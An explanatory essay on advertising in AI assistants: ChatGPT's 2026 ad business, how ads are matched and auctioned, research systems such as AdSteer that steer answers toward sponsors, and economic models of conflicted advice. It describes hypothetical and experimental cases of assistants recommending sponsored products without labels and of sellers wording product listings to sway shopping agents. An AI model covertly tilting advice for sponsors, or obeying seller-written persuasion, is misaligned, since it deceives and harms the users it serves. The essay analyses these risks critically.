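# Advertising-funded AI assistants and the incentive to persuade users

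## What advertising-funded assistants are, and why children's advertising is a useful comparison

An advertising-funded AI assistant is a chatbot that is free or cheap to use because companies cover some or all of its costs by paying to promote their products on the same screen as its answers. Newspapers, broadcast television and web search have long earned money from advertising. People use an assistant a little differently. They ask it for advice, often while deciding what to buy, and tell it a good deal about themselves.

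The largest example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI makes and which began showing advertisements in February 2026. OpenAI now has to please both users, who want good advice, and advertisers, who want those users to buy things. People have only recently begun to ask whether advertisers' interests distort a chatbot's advice, and what could be done about it. Governments, broadcasters and psychologists have argued over a similar question about advertising to children for about fifty years.

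### What goes into an answer, and who pays for it

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that engineers train on an enormous amount of text until it predicts well what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant, which responds to a request instead of merely continuing it. When someone asks which laptop to buy, the model composes a reply piece by piece rather than looking up a stored answer. Everything in the text it has been given can affect the reply, including the question, the earlier conversation, and usually a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company running the chatbot that users normally do not see. The company can use the system prompt to tell the model to keep answers short, give no legal advice, or recommend the house brand first. Adding such instructions does not require retraining the model.

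An advertiser can reach the user in two ways. With separate placement, one system writes the answer and another chooses a labelled advertisement that appears beside or below it. With in-answer advertising, the promotion is part of the answer's text. ChatGPT uses separate placement. OpenAI matches advertisements to the conversation and promises that they do not influence what the model writes.

Both kinds create a possible conflict of interest, because the answer that best serves the user may not be the one that earns the company most. Suppose someone asks how to get a wine stain out of a carpet. The best answer may be something already in the kitchen cupboard, which nobody pays to advertise. A subscription company loses nothing by saying so, but a company that earns money when people click on ads for carpet cleaners gives up a little revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*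 (2026) reports that in most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now either pay per click or bid for an outcome they want.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or chooses. For example, a woman asks an assistant to help her choose between two laptops and mentions that she travels a lot. The assistant replies that the more expensive one runs twice as long on a charge, which is probably worth the extra money for a traveller. This is persuasion, but there is nothing wrong with it, because the assistant states its reason, and she can check the battery figures or decide that she doesn't care about battery life.

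Now suppose that the maker of the more expensive laptop is paying, and the assistant falsely adds that the price goes up at midnight. This is manipulation, which means influence that works by hiding its purpose, misleading, or exploiting a weakness, so that the person cannot weigh it properly.

An assistant can manipulate a user without lying. If it describes only the sponsor's laptop, accurately, but doesn't mention the sponsorship, it hides the purpose of the recommendation, and the user will give the recommendation more weight than she otherwise would. A plainly labelled advertisement can still manipulate people by playing on their loneliness or panic about debt. A disclosure, which is a label or statement that something is paid for, helps with hidden purposes but does much less about false claims and exploited weaknesses.

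### ChatGPT's advertising business at the end of 2026

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to test advertising in ChatGPT, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It also extended ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month subscription, to the United States and every other country where ChatGPT is available. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the test would cover logged-in American adults on the free and Go plans. OpenAI presented the test as a way to make powerful AI accessible to more people.

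Advertisements in ChatGPT went live on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), users of the free plan can turn them off if they accept fewer free messages a day. This choice makes it unusually clear that the advertisements pay for free messages. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to people who say they are under 18, or whom it predicts to be under 18, and it keeps advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

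Within six weeks of the launch, ChatGPT's advertising business had more than 600 advertisers and was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*, which cites Reuters. In late March OpenAI said that its measures of consumer trust had not changed, though it gave no figures, and it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 11 August it had added Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later, in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), it announced 31 more countries. On 31 August it said the business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year.

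OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the service covered 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 20,000 advertisers for late August. Some of that fivefold increase may come from how advertisers were counted, since OpenAI's figure includes everyone who has run a campaign since February, even those who ran one and stopped.

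The most quoted figure came from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, who told a conference on 3 December that the advertising business had reached a $3 billion run rate on Cyber Monday (30 November), the online shopping day after Thanksgiving weekend. It had reached $2 billion less than a month earlier. A run rate takes what a company earned over a short period and projects it over a full year, so it can mislead when the period was unusually strong or weak, as EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) points out. Friar's figure was based on a single day, one of the best of the year for online sales, when OpenAI took in roughly $8 million from advertising. Friar herself cautioned that "it is taking a one-day, so I don't want to oversell it," according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, a reprint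 from TechCrunch.

OpenAI has not published a total for its 2026 advertising revenue, but the reported annualized rates allow a rough estimate. They were $100 million in late March, $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion in early November. Assuming the rate rose steadily between those dates, advertisements will have earned between $0.8 billion and $1 billion over the whole year, depending on December, or about a third of the headline number.

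Advertising is also a small part of OpenAI's income. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A full quarter of advertising at August's rate would have brought in $250 million, or 2.5% of that. By the end of November, OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Advertising's pace of $2 billion a year is about 4% of that total.

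The small share is not very reassuring. The same TechCrunch article reports that advertising was growing fast, while total revenue had hardly grown in two months and had fallen short of projections. OpenAI is also still far from making a profit. Its $2 billion a year from advertising comes to about $1.70 for each of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, while a year of Go costs $96. (The figure per person who sees advertisements is higher, because subscribers to the more expensive plans see none and some countries have none yet.) OpenAI therefore has a lot of room to earn more from each free user by showing more advertisements, charging more for them, or making them more effective.

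### How the plans differ

Advertising reaches only some of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI calls advertising one pillar of its business, alongside consumer subscriptions, products for organisations, and fees from developers who build on its models. Anthropic, a rival American company, promotes its assistant Claude as free of advertising in the chat, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT starts limited advertising rollout in the US*.

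| Assistant and plan | Who pays for it | Advertisements in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | Advertisers, in part | Yes, unless the user accepts fewer daily messages |
| ChatGPT Go | The user ($8 a month) and advertisers | Yes |
| ChatGPT Plus and Pro | The user, by subscription | No |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Education | Organisations | No |
| Claude | Subscribers and business customers | No (Anthropic's position in February 2026) |

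Companies can change which plans carry advertisements. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI has said it will always offer a plan without advertisements but left open the possibility of putting them on other paid plans.

The last column can also leave out an assistant's indirect value to an advertising business. Google and Meta both run assistants, and both grew rich by selling advertising, Google beside search results and Meta in social feeds. Even a chat window without advertisements could help such a company sell advertising elsewhere, by keeping people on its products or by revealing what they are thinking of buying.

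### Why compare this with advertising to children

The longest public argument about persuading people who may not recognise persuasion has been about advertising to children. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether young children understand what a commercial is for. Critics argue that they don't and have called for restrictions. Some countries have restricted or banned such advertising, and researchers have then measured the effects. There is no comparable record for chatbots, because ChatGPT began showing advertisements only ten months ago.

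An obvious difficulty with the comparison is that most people who use assistants are adults. Laws on advertising to children often set the age limit at 12, because many researchers hold that children can recognise an advertisement and view it critically by that age. An adult who sees a box marked "sponsored" under a recipe knows that it is an advertisement. If children are protected because they cannot yet understand advertising, that reason does not apply to adults, and anyone who extends the argument to them needs another reason.

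A person who knows what advertising is may still fail to spot it in a particular reply. Digital Watch reports that in the months before ChatGPT launched advertising, people shared screenshots that seemed to show advertisements in its responses. OpenAI described the apparent advertisements as suggestions. The people sharing the screenshots had presumably seen advertisements all their lives, but they could not tell from the screen whether anyone had paid for the placement.

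Children's media went through a similar change, from television commercials to unboxing videos. A commercial interrupts the programme, and the break can help a child notice the advertisement. An unboxing video on YouTube has no such break. A cheerful presenter opens a toy and plays with it, and the toy's maker may have paid for the whole video. Children come to think of these presenters as friends and so trust their recommendations. ChatGPT's present advertisements are closer to the commercial, but advertising within answers would be closer to the video, because the recommendation would come from the same friendly source as the rest of the help.

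An experiment from the University of Liverpool suggests that a commercial tie can affect a trusted figure's influence even outside the advertisement. Jason Halford and his colleagues studied 181 children and a crisp commercial starring Gary Lineker, a former footballer who presented a sports programme on British television. Children who saw the commercial ate more crisps than children who saw commercials for toys or nuts. A clip of Lineker presenting his programme had the same effect, though it contained no advertisement to label. This is limited evidence, since eating crisps after a video is very different from choosing insurance as an adult. But a regulator who looks only at labelled advertisements would miss any such influence.

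In some ways, an adult using an advertising-funded assistant looks worse protected than a child watching television commercials. Children mostly pester their parents to buy things, so someone with money and some experience stands between the commercial and the purchase. An adult alone with an assistant has no such person. Every child watching a channel also saw the same commercial, and parents, critics and officials could watch it too. OpenAI picks each advertisement to fit the conversation and, where the user's settings allow, past chats, so outsiders cannot find out what a given user saw just by opening the assistant themselves.

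## How an advertisement gets into a conversation

An advertiser can place ads separately from a chatbot's answers, as on ChatGPT, or within them. It can also reach users less directly, by getting the company that runs the chatbot to instruct the model to favour the advertiser, or by influencing the tools that an AI agent consults when it shops for someone.

### Separate placement in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Engineering* page lists a post called *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, dated 21 October 2026. A day later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) described the main steps.

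Before the user types anything, an advertiser uploads its ad and sets a budget and a bid in Ads Manager, a website that OpenAI introduced in May in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ad consists of a headline, short description, image, logo and link, and the advertiser can add hints about the context in which it belongs. Some advertisers can also list phrases that restrict where their ads appear.

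When someone asks ChatGPT for help planning a first camping trip, the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "First night outdoors with the kids" and "family tents" have no words in common, but their embeddings would be close. The system then searches an index for ads whose embeddings are close to those of the conversation. The search is approximate, which makes it fast but means it occasionally misses a match.

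A language model that OpenAI fine-tuned for this job interprets the conversation and nominates candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes it as an orchestrator that tracks what the user wants over several messages. Filters check whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to get a response. They also apply OpenAI's policies, spread out each campaign's spending and remove duplicates. An auction tool, not the language model, sets the placement and price. A final check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the reply.

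The ad system uses different models and code from the system that writes answers, so if the ad system fails, replies aren't delayed. The separation also keeps advertisers' text away from the model that writes the answers. OpenAI could still change that model for commercial reasons without giving it any advertiser's text.

In the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, a member of OpenAI's advertising staff says the company matches ads to conversations itself because advertisers never see the conversations. Advertisers can still influence the match through their wording, because the system uses the ad's headline, description and linked page. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* recommends describing what a product is good for, whom it suits and when it helps. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) describes an automated process through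 which OpenAI can also modify headlines, resize images, change links and translate text.

The user sees the finished ad with its label, can ask why it appeared, and can dismiss it, but doesn't see the losing ads or their bids. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an ad opens a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. OpenAI's separation of answers from ads applies to the conversation before the click, whereas the agent the user talks to afterwards is itself the advertisement.

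### A worked auction

Suppose three companies want the space below the camping answer, and each has bid the most it will pay for a click. An ad earns nothing if nobody clicks it, so search engines have long multiplied each bid by the predicted click rate, the share of viewers they expect to click, instead of simply picking the highest bid. The result is the amount an ad would be expected to earn per appearance if the advertiser paid its full bid. This example is invented, and ChatGPT's formula may differ.

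| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Bid × click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor shop | $2.50 | 2% | 5 cents |
| Tent maker | $4.00 | 1% | 4 cents |
| Travel insurer | $6.00 | 0.5% | 3 cents |

The outdoor shop wins despite making the lowest bid. Under a second-price rule, it pays only the amount it needed to match the runner-up, the tent maker. The tent maker's score is 4 cents, and 4 cents divided by the shop's 2% click rate is $2.00 per click. This rule makes it sensible for advertisers to bid what a click is worth to them. If a click is worth $2.50 to the shop, bidding less wouldn't lower the price and might lose it the space.

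On average, the platform earns 2% of $2.00, or 4 cents, each time the ad appears. If the shop writes a better headline and doubles its click rate to 4%, its price per click falls to $1.00 and the platform still earns 4 cents. But if all three ads double their click rates, the shop still pays $2.00 per click and the platform's earnings double to 8 cents. An advertiser therefore gains from making its own ad more clickable, and the platform gains when ads in general become more clickable.

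This calculation doesn't directly include whether the camper needs a new tent. The click rate partly reflects this, since people tend to ignore ads for things they don't want, but a misleading headline also raises the click rate.

### Advertising inside the answer

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a research system, described in *AdSteer*, that shifts these probabilities towards a sponsor's name as the model writes.

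AdSteer first finds a suitable sponsor. Each ad comes with a set of short phrases describing what a user might want. The ad for the writing tool ProWritingAid, for instance, has "improve analytical writing" and "grammar checking tools". AdSteer uses embeddings to compare the user's question with these phrases and loads the keywords of the best matches.

The model then starts its answer without interference. If it writes the first token of a sponsored keyword, AdSteer tracks the match but does not change any scores. If the next token also fits, AdSteer starts adding a bonus to the scores of tokens that would continue the keyword. It stops when the keyword is complete, when the model writes something else, or when the bonus has faded. A small trained network sets the size of the bonus and how fast it fades.

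A bonus of *b* multiplies a token's probability by *e^b*, and the system then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the next token of a brand name has a 10% chance, a bonus of 2 raises its weight from 0.10 to about 0.74. The other tokens keep their combined weight of 0.90, so the token's chance becomes 0.74 out of 1.64, or about 45%.

This method can't help a brand that the model never begins to name. The prompts may have helped get the model to start naming the advertised brands. On shopping searches, AdSteer's input averaged about 425 tokens or more, compared with 5 for a method that began by answering the question alone, which suggests that the model also received text about the ads.

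Lin and colleagues trained the small network to increase the commercial value of the keywords in a reply while keeping the wording close to what the model would have written anyway. A brand name counts for 3 points, and a general category such as "electronics" counts for 1. The training reward has no term for whether the product suits the user.

A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded replies from AdSteer and four other methods of adding ads on a scale from 0 to 90. On shopping searches, the AdSteer versions in the main comparison scored 74 to 78 for accuracy and 77 to 84 for trust, while the other methods scored 51 to 61 for accuracy and 35 to 38 for trust. On questions from real chatbot users, the best version of AdSteer scored only slightly higher overall than the best of the other methods (74.1 to 72.0), and several versions scored lower than that method.

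The main comparison includes no ad-free replies, so it can show which method does the least damage but not how much damage advertising does. Length may also have affected the shopping scores, because AI judges often favour longer answers. AdSteer generated nearly 600 tokens per question, while the method that put ads in the system prompt generated 43.

A high trust score is not clearly a good result for an advertisement. One user in the tests searched for "herbal supplements for bloating". AdSteer included a sponsored product, Enzymedica BeanAssist, in its list of recommendations and mentioned it again under "Tips". The reply says the product contains digestive enzymes, which are not a herb, and the printed extract has no label showing that the recommendation is sponsored. The system could add one, because it records each completed keyword with billing information, so a company using this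 method would know which words an advertiser had paid for.

#### Adding ads to a finished reply

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the model write an ordinary answer first, then places ready-made ads between its passages without changing a sentence. The platform can check the ads in advance and label them. An advertiser controls the text of its ad and its bids, but never sees the user's question.

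Advertisers bid on broad subjects, such as hotels or food, which Xu and colleagues call genres. The platform estimates how likely the reader is to be interested in each genre at each gap in the answer. Suppose a hotel chain bids 8 cents on hotels and 1 cent on food, and a user asks about visiting New York. After a paragraph about where to stay, the estimates might be 70% for hotels and 20% for food, which makes the gap worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 cents to the chain. After a paragraph about restaurants, they might be 10% for hotels and 80% for food, which makes the gap worth 1.6 cents.

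The system chooses the arrangement of ads with the highest total value and charges each winner what its presence costs the other advertisers. Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. If the hotel chain takes a space worth 4 cents to a rival, and nothing else changes, it pays 4 cents. With perfect estimates, no advertiser could gain by lying about its values. Real estimates contain errors, but Xu and colleagues prove that the possible gain from lying shrinks as the errors get smaller. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 spaces, a laptop ran the auction in about 1.25 seconds.

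Xu and colleagues asked 36 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well ads fit their surroundings in 310 combinations of genre and position across seven answers. GPT-5's ratings correlated at about 0.66 with the human averages, so a platform could automate the rating fairly well. The original answer stays intact, which is an advantage over AdSteer, but an ad that fits in is not necessarily useful. The "social welfare" that the auction maximises includes the gains of advertisers and the platform but not the reader's. In an accompanying survey of 48 people, 65% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable.

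### Instructions in the system prompt

An operator, meaning a company that runs a chatbot, can insert advertising without an auction or access to the model's probabilities. For example, a travel site that rents a language model can add a line to the system prompt telling the model to recommend a partner's hotels whenever someone asks where to stay. The partner negotiates the wording with the site. The user sees only the recommendation unless the site chooses to disclose the deal.

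The advertiser gives up some control in return for this simplicity, because the model determines how the promotion appears. Lin and colleagues note that the model often leaves out or alters the brand name. The method can also waste tokens. In their tests on shopping searches, putting ads in the system prompt used about 3,000 tokens per question, three times as many as AdSteer, nearly all of them for reading the instructions and ads.

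### Advertising to software agents

An AI agent carries out a task by using other software. Suppose someone tells an agent to buy a family tent for under $200. The agent sends a query to a shop's search tool and gets back ten products with prices and descriptions. That text goes into the model's context along with the user's request, and the model compares the tents and picks one.

A tent maker could pay the shop for a higher place in the results, or write the tent's description so that a language model is more likely to recommend it. Search Engine Journal, the trade site that published Osmundson's article, advertises a webinar on how shopping agents choose products and how sellers can make their pages readable to AI.

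When an agent shops for a tent, the user may see only the tent in the basket and a sentence or two of reasons. If the shop marks a result as sponsored, the user learns this only if the agent passes the label on. But an agent can compare ten specifications without getting tired or being swayed by an attractive photograph. It could help an adult resist advertising, as a parent helps a child who has seen a toy commercial, provided that the seller hasn't found out what persuades the agent.

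### What advertisers pay for and measure

OpenAI at first charged advertisers per thousand views, and in May 2026 it added payment per click. In the camping example, a thousand views produce 20 clicks at $2.00 each, so the shop pays $40. If one of those 20 people buys something, the shop has paid $40 for a sale.

OpenAI offers advertisers a pixel and a Conversions API to count sales. The pixel is code on the advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there, and the API lets the advertiser's own computers send the same kind of information. Advertisers receive totals, not individual conversations. OpenAI also uses the results to improve its choice of ads. A system that learns from purchases will tend to find the moments when people are most ready to buy, and some of those may be moments of weakness. OpenAI has guardrails meant to keep ads out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable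 people.

An ad doesn't necessarily cause the sale that follows a click, since the customer might have bought the tent anyway. One way to find out is to show the ad in only some regions and compare sales there with sales elsewhere. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more measurement partnerships on 5 October, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring regional experiments with three firms.

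The same article gives some early results. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer attributed to ChatGPT ads than its average for paid search. For the wellness brand Dose, a measurement firm found a statistically significant rise in sales, with 67% of the additional purchases coming from new customers. At Portland Leather, 93% of visitors from ChatGPT ads were new. Only the Dose result addresses whether the ads caused sales. The WeightWatchers figure doesn't show how many customers would have joined anyway, and Portland Leather's counts visitors, who may have bought nothing. OpenAI also chose these examples to attract advertisers.

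OpenAI reported in March that users rarely dismissed the ads. This is weak evidence that users liked them, since ignoring an ad takes even less effort than dismissing it. OpenAI is also developing pilots with two advertising-measurement companies, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, to check whether ads appear in suitable conversations. These checks are meant to reassure brands about where their ads appear, so they help users only where users and brands have the same interests.

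When OpenAI introduced payment per click, it argued that a click can be a meaningful signal of relevance. Three months later, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that the ads were getting clicks at a reasonable rate, but that "the problem came after the click." People evidently click on ads that have little to do with their conversation. A shortage of competing ads could contribute to these mismatches, because a poor match can win an auction when there is no better one. ChatGPT has had unfilled ad space, and The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes agreements with two advertising-technology companies to bring in more advertisers. More bidders would give the system better matches to choose from, but if it ranks ads by predicted clicks, it can still select an ad that people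 regret clicking.

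## How advertising revenue puts pressure on answers

ChatGPT's separate ad system currently gives sponsors no direct way to change what the assistant recommends, but OpenAI could redesign it. Older businesses in which an adviser's income depends on what the customer buys can help show whether OpenAI would gain from doing so.

### Salespeople who also give advice

A bank employee who earns commission on pension plans may also have to tell customers whether a plan suits them. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani 2008, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009) models this conflict mathematically. In the model, a firm hires an agent to find customers and advise them about a product that benefits some and harms others. After talking to a customer, the agent has an estimate, *q*, of the chance that the product is suitable.

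The agent earns a salary *w* if the customer doesn't buy, and the salary plus a commission *b* if the customer does. But the firm discovers a fraction *d* of unsuitable sales, for instance because the customer complains, and then the agent gets nothing. A sale therefore pays *w + b* with probability 1 − *d*(1 − *q*), while sending the customer away pays *w* for certain. The agent's lowest acceptable *q* is the one at which these are worth the same:

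*b / w = d(1 − q) / [1 − d(1 − q)]*

Suppose an agent's salary is $900, the commission is $100, and the firm discovers half of all unsuitable sales. If a customer has an 80% chance of being suited to the product, selling to them carries a 10% risk (half of 20%) of losing both the salary and the commission. The sale is then worth an average of $900 (90% of $1,000), the same as the salary alone, so the agent sells only to customers with at least an 80% chance of being suited. If the firm discovers only one in ten unsuitable sales, selling to a customer who is certain to be harmed still gives the agent a 90% chance of $1,000, so the agent has no financial reason to turn anyone away.

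Cutting the commission would give the agent less reason to look for customers, while raising the salary would mean paying more even when the agent finds nobody. The firm usually profits most by tolerating some bad sales, including some that lose it money after penalties. Inderst and Ottaviani prove that advice gets better when penalties rise or the firm detects more bad sales. It gets worse when customers are harder to find, because the firm then needs stronger incentives to sell.

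Part of Inderst and Ottaviani's model doesn't carry over to chatbots. People open ChatGPT on their own, so nobody has to pay a language model to find them. Inderst and Ottaviani also show that an owner who advises customers herself keeps a higher standard than a firm that relies on an agent. But the owner still weighs the profit from a sale against the expected penalty, and so would a company deciding how its chatbot should recommend products.

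The customers in the model also know roughly how bad the advice is, so they pay less for the product. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *How (not) to Pay for Advice*, consider customers who don't realise that their adviser has a conflict of interest, and find that commissions can let sellers exploit them as much as possible. They also find that wary customers may accept commissions even though the advice will be biased. Someone could sensibly prefer a free chatbot with slightly biased answers to an unbiased one that costs $20 a month, provided she knows about the bias.

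### Platforms that send people the long way round

Like a shopping mall or a search engine, an assistant guides people to sellers. Supermarkets put milk and bread at the back, and mall designers put connecting escalators at opposite ends of a floor, so that shoppers walk past more goods on the way. In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, a 2007 working paper published in a journal in 2011, Hagiu and Jullien study when this kind of diversion is profitable.

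In their basic model, a website knows which of two shops each user would prefer, but the user doesn't. Visiting a shop takes effort, more for some people than for others. The site can send a user straight to the preferred shop or to the other one first. A diverted user looks around the wrong shop, perhaps buys something, and then goes on to the right one, so the site earns money from both visits. But users know how often the site diverts people, and those who find shopping most tiresome stop using it.

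For a site that has been giving perfectly honest directions, a little diversion raises profit if

*r₂ × [F(H) − F(L)] > r₁ × (H − L) × f(H)*

*H* is the value to a user of visiting the preferred shop, and *L* is the value of visiting the other shop. The site earns an average of *r₁* from a visit to a preferred shop and *r₂* from a visit to the other. *F(x)* is the share of users whose effort per visit is at most *x*, and *f(H)* measures how many users are about to give up. The left side is the extra revenue from users who would otherwise have visited only their preferred shop, and the right side is the revenue lost when users give up.

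If the effort required varies evenly across users, a small amount of diversion loses the site one user for every extra visit it gains. The condition then simplifies to *r₂ > r₁*, meaning the site diverts people whenever it earns more from the shop they like less. Hagiu and Jullien suggest fashion magazines as an extreme case. Most readers presumably prefer the articles, but nearly all the profit comes from advertisements, so the articles are hard to find.

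The result depends on users knowing how often the site diverts them. If they couldn't tell, the site would always have an incentive to divert them slightly more than they expected. Users would come to expect this, and its directions would eventually be no more useful than a coin toss. Hagiu and Jullien conclude that a public commitment is in the site's own interest. ChatGPT's users would have trouble verifying such a commitment. They can't audit whether someone has subtly tweaked the answers to favour a product, as *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out.

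Charging users for access also weakens a platform's incentive to divert them, according to a later paper by Hagiu and Jullien, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*. Their first paper shows that fees usually don't remove the incentive completely. This matters for ChatGPT Go, whose subscribers pay and still see ads.

A chatbot could do more damage than the website in the model, whose users all eventually reach the right shop. Someone who asks a chatbot for a tent may buy the first one it recommends and never hear about a better one.

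### When a biased answer pays

A company that tilts an answer towards a sponsor earns a little more from that conversation but may lose the user. Tilting pays when

*extra revenue > chance the user notices × chance that a user who notices leaves × the user's future value*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a tilted answer earns the company an extra 2 cents, one in five users who notice the tilt will leave, and each user is worth $10 in future profit. The company then loses an average of $2 each time a user notices. It breaks even if 1% of users notice, since 1% of $2 is 2 cents.

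| Users who notice | Expected loss per answer | Result after the extra 2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 cents | Loses 18 cents |
| 1% | 2 cents | Breaks even |
| 0.1% | 0.2 cents | Gains 1.8 cents |

When very few users notice that an answer has been tilted, their anger has little effect on the expected loss. In the last row, tilting the answer would still be profitable if every user who noticed left for good, because the expected loss would be only 1 cent.

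The break-even point also depends on how much the user is worth. For a subscriber worth $100, it falls to 0.1%, so the company has to be ten times as confident of getting away with it. Free users are worth much less. ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in about $1.70 a year per weekly user in November, and at that rate one user would take nearly six years to bring in $10.

This calculation assumes that each user finds out alone and tells nobody, but a journalist, a researcher or an unhappy employee could expose the practice to everyone at once. Suppose the company tilts a million answers and earns an extra $20,000. If exposure drove away 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, each worth $10 to the company, it would lose $120 million. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure, the expected loss would be $120,000, six times the gain. A company that properly weighs the risk to its reputation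 therefore has a strong reason not to tilt answers for such a small gain.

The reason not to tilt answers weakens as the scheme grows. A billion tilted answers would earn $20 million, and the company would profit on average if the chance of exposure were below one in six. Tilting more answers also raises the chance of getting caught, but it is hard to prove, because a model can recommend a popular brand for innocent reasons. For instance, the screenshots of apparent ads in ChatGPT couldn't show whether anyone had paid.

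A company could also end up with biased answers without anyone deciding to bias them. Suppose it tests two versions of its assistant for a fortnight and keeps the one that earns more. The extra revenue shows up within days, while any loss of trust may take years to appear, so the test will favour a version that nudges people towards advertised products.

### What happened to web search

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over the people searching. Google, the company they founded, began selling search ads in 2000.

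Google kept the ads formally separate from its ordinary results, and it has long maintained that advertisers can't buy a higher place in those results. But it changed how the ads looked a good deal. For years it put them above the results on a shaded background. In 2013 it replaced the shading with a small yellow "Ad" tag. It later made the tag green, like the web addresses in the ordinary results, and then plain black, before switching to the word "Sponsored".

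An ad's position matters as well as its label. Hagiu and Jullien noted in 2009 that Google's eleventh ordinary result was harder to reach than a less relevant ad on the first page, because it appeared on the second page, which most users never opened. In January 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist argued in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security) that Google now serves its own needs better than its users', and that its paid placements are at times indistinguishable from ordinary results. They put Google's advertising revenue since 2001 at more than $1.6 trillion.

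Brin and Page were therefore partly right. Google could make its results page more useful to advertisers by changing everything around the rankings, without selling the rankings themselves. Similarly, ChatGPT's answers could remain independent while the ads move up the screen and come to look more like the text above them.

Users mostly stayed with Google, perhaps because they didn't mind the ads or saw no good alternative. A US court has since ruled Google a monopolist. ChatGPT's users can switch more easily for now, because several rivals offer assistants of similar quality. In the break-even example, this makes users who notice more likely to leave, but it doesn't help users who don't notice.

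### What the companies and their critics say

OpenAI says that ads never influence answers and that ad revenue pays for wide access. In its January 2026 principles, it said that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue and doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The access argument is serious because many of ChatGPT's users couldn't afford a subscription and each answer costs money to produce. A free assistant with some ads may well be better for these users than no assistant.

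OpenAI also badly needs the money. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts its 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its projected capital spending at $115 billion by 2029. Schneier's essay notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". In *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, Tangermann writes that Altman described ads as a "last resort" two years before OpenAI introduced them. Altman may have changed his mind, or OpenAI may have run out of other options.

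In *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), Anthropic argues against advertising in AI assistants. It gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes such as stress, habits or the bedroom, while one with ads would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the answers, because they reward a company for keeping people in the chat. It adds that researchers don't yet understand very well how the goals set for a model shape its behaviour, so an advertising incentive could have unplanned effects.

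Anthropic profits from this argument, since it earns its money from businesses and subscribers and advertised Claude during the Super Bowl with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports Altman's reply that OpenAI would obviously never run ads like the ones Anthropic depicted, and that advertising brings AI to people who can't pay. Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT, so Anthropic gives up less revenue by going without ads. Anthropic concedes in its post that other companies might reasonably choose differently, and that transparent or opt-in advertising might avoid some of the problems.

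An assistant without ads can still have conflicts of interest. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users who ask it to. If Anthropic ever took a commission on them, it would be in much the same position as the bank employee with the pension plans.

Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with ads in 2024 and has reportedly since withdrawn them. It also sells subscriptions, so it stands to gain if people think of it as the trustworthy option.

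Schneier and his co-author don't sell an AI assistant, but they advocate government funding for AI models that public agencies would build and run. They fear that a chatbot could promote a hotel chain, or even a political party, far more subtly than a page of search results can, because it responds to each person's questions and concerns.

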